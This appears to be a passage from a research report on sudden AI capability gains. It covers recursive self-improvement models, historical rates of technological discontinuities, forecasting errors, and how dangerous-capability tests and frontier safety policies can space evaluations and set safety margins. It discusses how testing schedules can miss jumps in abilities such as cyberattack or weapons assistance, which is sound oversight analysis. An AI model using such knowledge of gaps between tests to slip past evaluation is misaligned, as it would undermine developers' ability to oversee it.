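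Feedback could also produce a burst of progress that soon stalls. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no compute, the total would still be 50. The paper expects AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with architectures. If so, the feedback may be weakest for the kind of discovery that the billion-dollar scenario requires.

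*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents already contribute to leading research, but they have mostly made the easy improvements. This fits the nanoGPT record, to which agents had made only small contributions when METR studied it.

New algorithms may also need more compute before they are useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula,

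capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. But if T then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. Without the better algorithms, the same increase in compute would have raised it only to 1,000. Automated research could therefore appear to have stalled and then make the next expansion in compute much more productive than earlier ones. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend on scale this strictly, though the transformer is a milder case.

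Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better successor. His measure of feedback, R, divides the gain in research productivity from more capable AI by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1. However fast the research goes, their growth rate stays below

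ln(R) / τ

where τ is the length of the cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an initial advantage needs at least ten months to double. More researchers or compute can't remove that limit unless they shorten the cycle.

Rapid progress is poor evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. In Burtsev's model, heavy spending can produce fast progress even when R is below 1, and R can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates. The amplification can also end as ideas become scarcer. If R starts at 1.5, the benefit from AI stays constant, and ideas become scarcer at the rate his example assumes, R falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit of the current methods.

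Feedback can also cross company boundaries. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to 0.6 units of further progress at that company and, through published research or shared tools, 0.5 units at the other. Each company's internal feedback is below 1, but each unit of progress produces 1.1 units across the two companies. A company that measured only its own research would conclude that the feedback was fading, even though it was growing across both companies.

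## How should forecasts and safety tests allow for sudden gains?

None of these arguments gives a probability for a leap, so forecasters often start with how frequently other technologies have leapt. The research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrives. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

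### How often technologies have leapt

The AI Impacts study, last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty of them contained at least one discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve contained a jump of at least a hundred years that also broke clearly with the earlier trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced message speed by 2,085 years, and nuclear weapons advanced explosive energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years. On average, 1.4% of new data points were large, clear breaks. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this rate is roughly an upper limit for similar technologies.

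AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgements. For example, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating.

The study found no jump in chess program ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It also found no such jump in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won a major competition in 2012, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

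Ten years of progress in one leap is a very high bar when AI is improving so fast. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a model would have to gain 150 points at once, more than three times the gain from GPT-4 to the best model of late 2026. A leap of one year's progress could take a benchmark from 10% to 90% and still fall far short of that bar, so the low base rate is reassuring only about enormous leaps.

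### Abilities that start from nothing

AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) gives the example of a scooter brand. On the first day of production, the number of its scooters in the world goes from zero to one. Because there was no earlier progress, this counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step under the group's definition.

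The exclusion is reasonable for scooters, but many abilities in the emergence debate have the same form. If every small model scores at chance, the past rate of progress is zero, and any rise counts as infinitely large relative to it. The 1.4% figure doesn't cover such cases, so it isn't evidence that they are rare.

AI Impacts replies that if a new technology starts high on an important measure, it should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving. For example, an AI system that suddenly transformed the economy would also transform how much profit a company can make from given resources. Jumps in established measures are rare, so important technologies that start high should be rare too.

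This is a good argument about effects on the whole economy. It is weaker for a narrow, dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, because a model could do serious damage with it before any broad economic measure changed. For such abilities, testers need a finer measure that changes before a model's first full success.

### Where forecasters went wrong

Forecasters' errors can help show whether AI has advanced in leaps or just faster than people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some experts and some "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups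 also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, including MMLU.

The forecasters overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Later exercises collected numerical forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people who made forecasts about a year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one from the following spring.

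| Question | Date of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | About a year earlier | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | About a year earlier | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | About a year earlier | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | About a year earlier | 62% | 82% |
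| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | About a year earlier | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The last row looks like steady underestimation. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months, which was the long-run rate. Doubling every four months would have taken it past 6 hours.

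Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains his own errors similarly. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI suggests that some people forecasting Cybench scores ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores.

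The LiveCodeBench result looks more like a jump, but a reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute post that the test had only 15 problems. The previous leaders had solved one each and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the rise from 7% to 33% came from four more problems.

Mathematics is the best candidate for a leap that forecasters missed. Around the time of the 2025 survey, OpenAI's o3 model alone raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

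No AI system had solved such a problem before, so the researchers had no trend to extend. The rise in FrontierMath scores, to 41% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, was a warning. But Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. A forecaster can therefore predict a test score well and still misjudge what the system can do outside the test.

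Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Most of the errors look like underestimates of a steady rate. This is only moderate evidence against jumps, because a year-end score doesn't show whether the rise during the year was smooth.

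### The range of expectations for 2030

Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios that the OECD developed for 2030 and consider all four plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls, and AI systems still need a lot of human help with tasks that take people hours. In the second, progress slows and they become useful assistants. In the third, rapid progress continues and they can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fastest, they match or surpass people at cognitive work.

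There is little agreement about which pace of AI progress is most likely. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the next few years would include a two-year period with as much progress as 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%.

Based on the seven-month doubling time, the report projected that AI systems would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. That projection has already proved cautious, because the 3.1-hour result came three months after the report was published.

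### Tests that can catch a rise early

A test that counts only complete success may give no warning of a sudden gain. A model that gets each step of a ten-step cyberattack right half the time will almost never complete the whole attack. If testers set up each step separately and have the model try it 100 times, they will see success rates near 50% and can watch those rates rise in later models. They still need to run the full attack, because CSET notes that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice.

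Zero successes in a test also don't show that the true success rate is zero. After 100 failures in a row, it could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts in a test should therefore depend on how many a real attacker could make.

A single trained model may also be unrepresentative. If one run in five acquires an ability, a developer who trains one model will miss it 80% of the time, while five runs with different random seeds will all miss it only 33% of the time. Training a leading model five times is too expensive, but a developer could train smaller versions repeatedly to see whether the results split into two groups. Testing saved checkpoints from the main run costs far less. In one Pythia model, the ability to copy a string appeared within less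 than 1% of training, so tests at several checkpoints can reveal an ability while there is still time to prepare safeguards.

### How far a model can move between tests

Suppose that a model's time horizon doubles every four months and the developer tests every six. The horizon grows between tests by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If tests are six months apart and the horizon doubles every four months, a horizon of 3 hours at one test would be about 8.5 hours at the next. It would be only 5.4 hours with a doubling time of seven months, and 24 hours with a doubling time of two months. On a fixed test schedule, capability can therefore grow much more between tests when progress speeds up, which is when testing matters most.

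The same calculation gives a safety margin. If a developer needs stronger protections before the horizon reaches 24 hours, it should have them ready once a test shows 8.5 hours, because the next test might be too late. This margin allows only for steady growth. The first reasoning models were 4.7 points above the older trend on Epoch's index, which is equivalent to nearly one extra doubling of the horizon. To allow for another jump of that size, the developer would need the protections ready once a test shows about 4.4 hours.

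Developers need an even wider margin to allow for measurement error. METR's range of estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned more than a factor of ten, so a developer that used only the central estimate could already have a model over the limit it had set.

### What safety frameworks require

Several leading AI developers have published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy in its original 2024 survey set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and committed the company to testing whether its models were approaching them.

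Anthropic's earlier policy spaced tests by growth as well as time. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the policy called for full testing after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these rules no longer apply.

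The fourfold trigger still allowed large changes between full tests. If each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds an estimated 6.5 index points, a fourfold increase adds about 9. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, that could raise a score from 18% to 77%. A trigger based on training would also not respond to changes in the software around the model, such as the change of harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

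The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, covers more kinds of change. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market, and run lighter tests at set trigger points. These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation at the time of use or the tools a model can reach. Companies choose their own trigger points and must justify them, so how much a model can change between tests depends on the company.

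The code also asks companies to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. CSET stresses that companies must set the tiers in advance and base them on measurable capabilities, which stops them from relaxing their standards just before a release. But the forecasting record suggests that a company's estimated dates could be too late, especially if the company bases them on an old trend.

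METR (2025) published a sample framework that follows the code's structure. It includes trigger points for lighter and full tests, and calls for "appropriate safety margins". The appropriate margin depends on the time between tests and the size of jump a developer wants it to cover, as in the 24-hour example.

### When a smooth average hides a dangerous ability

A critic could object that this relies too much on general trends. Bengio and colleagues warn that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. If an index averages 50 tests and a model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them, the average rises by only two points. An increase that small would go unnoticed among the ordinary differences between models, even if that test measured skill at making weapons.

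Developers should use general measures to decide when to test, and specific tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. They can list the few abilities that would do the most harm, break each into steps and measure those steps in every new model, without having to predict every ability.

This works only for dangers that people have thought of and can break into steps. CSET points out that it would be hard to design a partial-credit score for planning a biological attack. In a RAND Corporation experiment, groups of researchers with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring such plans. Trials of this kind for GPT-4 were not finished until almost a year after its release. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year.

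METR's sample framework adds open-ended testing for dangers that nobody has listed. Testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of following a fixed set of tasks. They can find an ability this way, but they can't show that a model lacks one.
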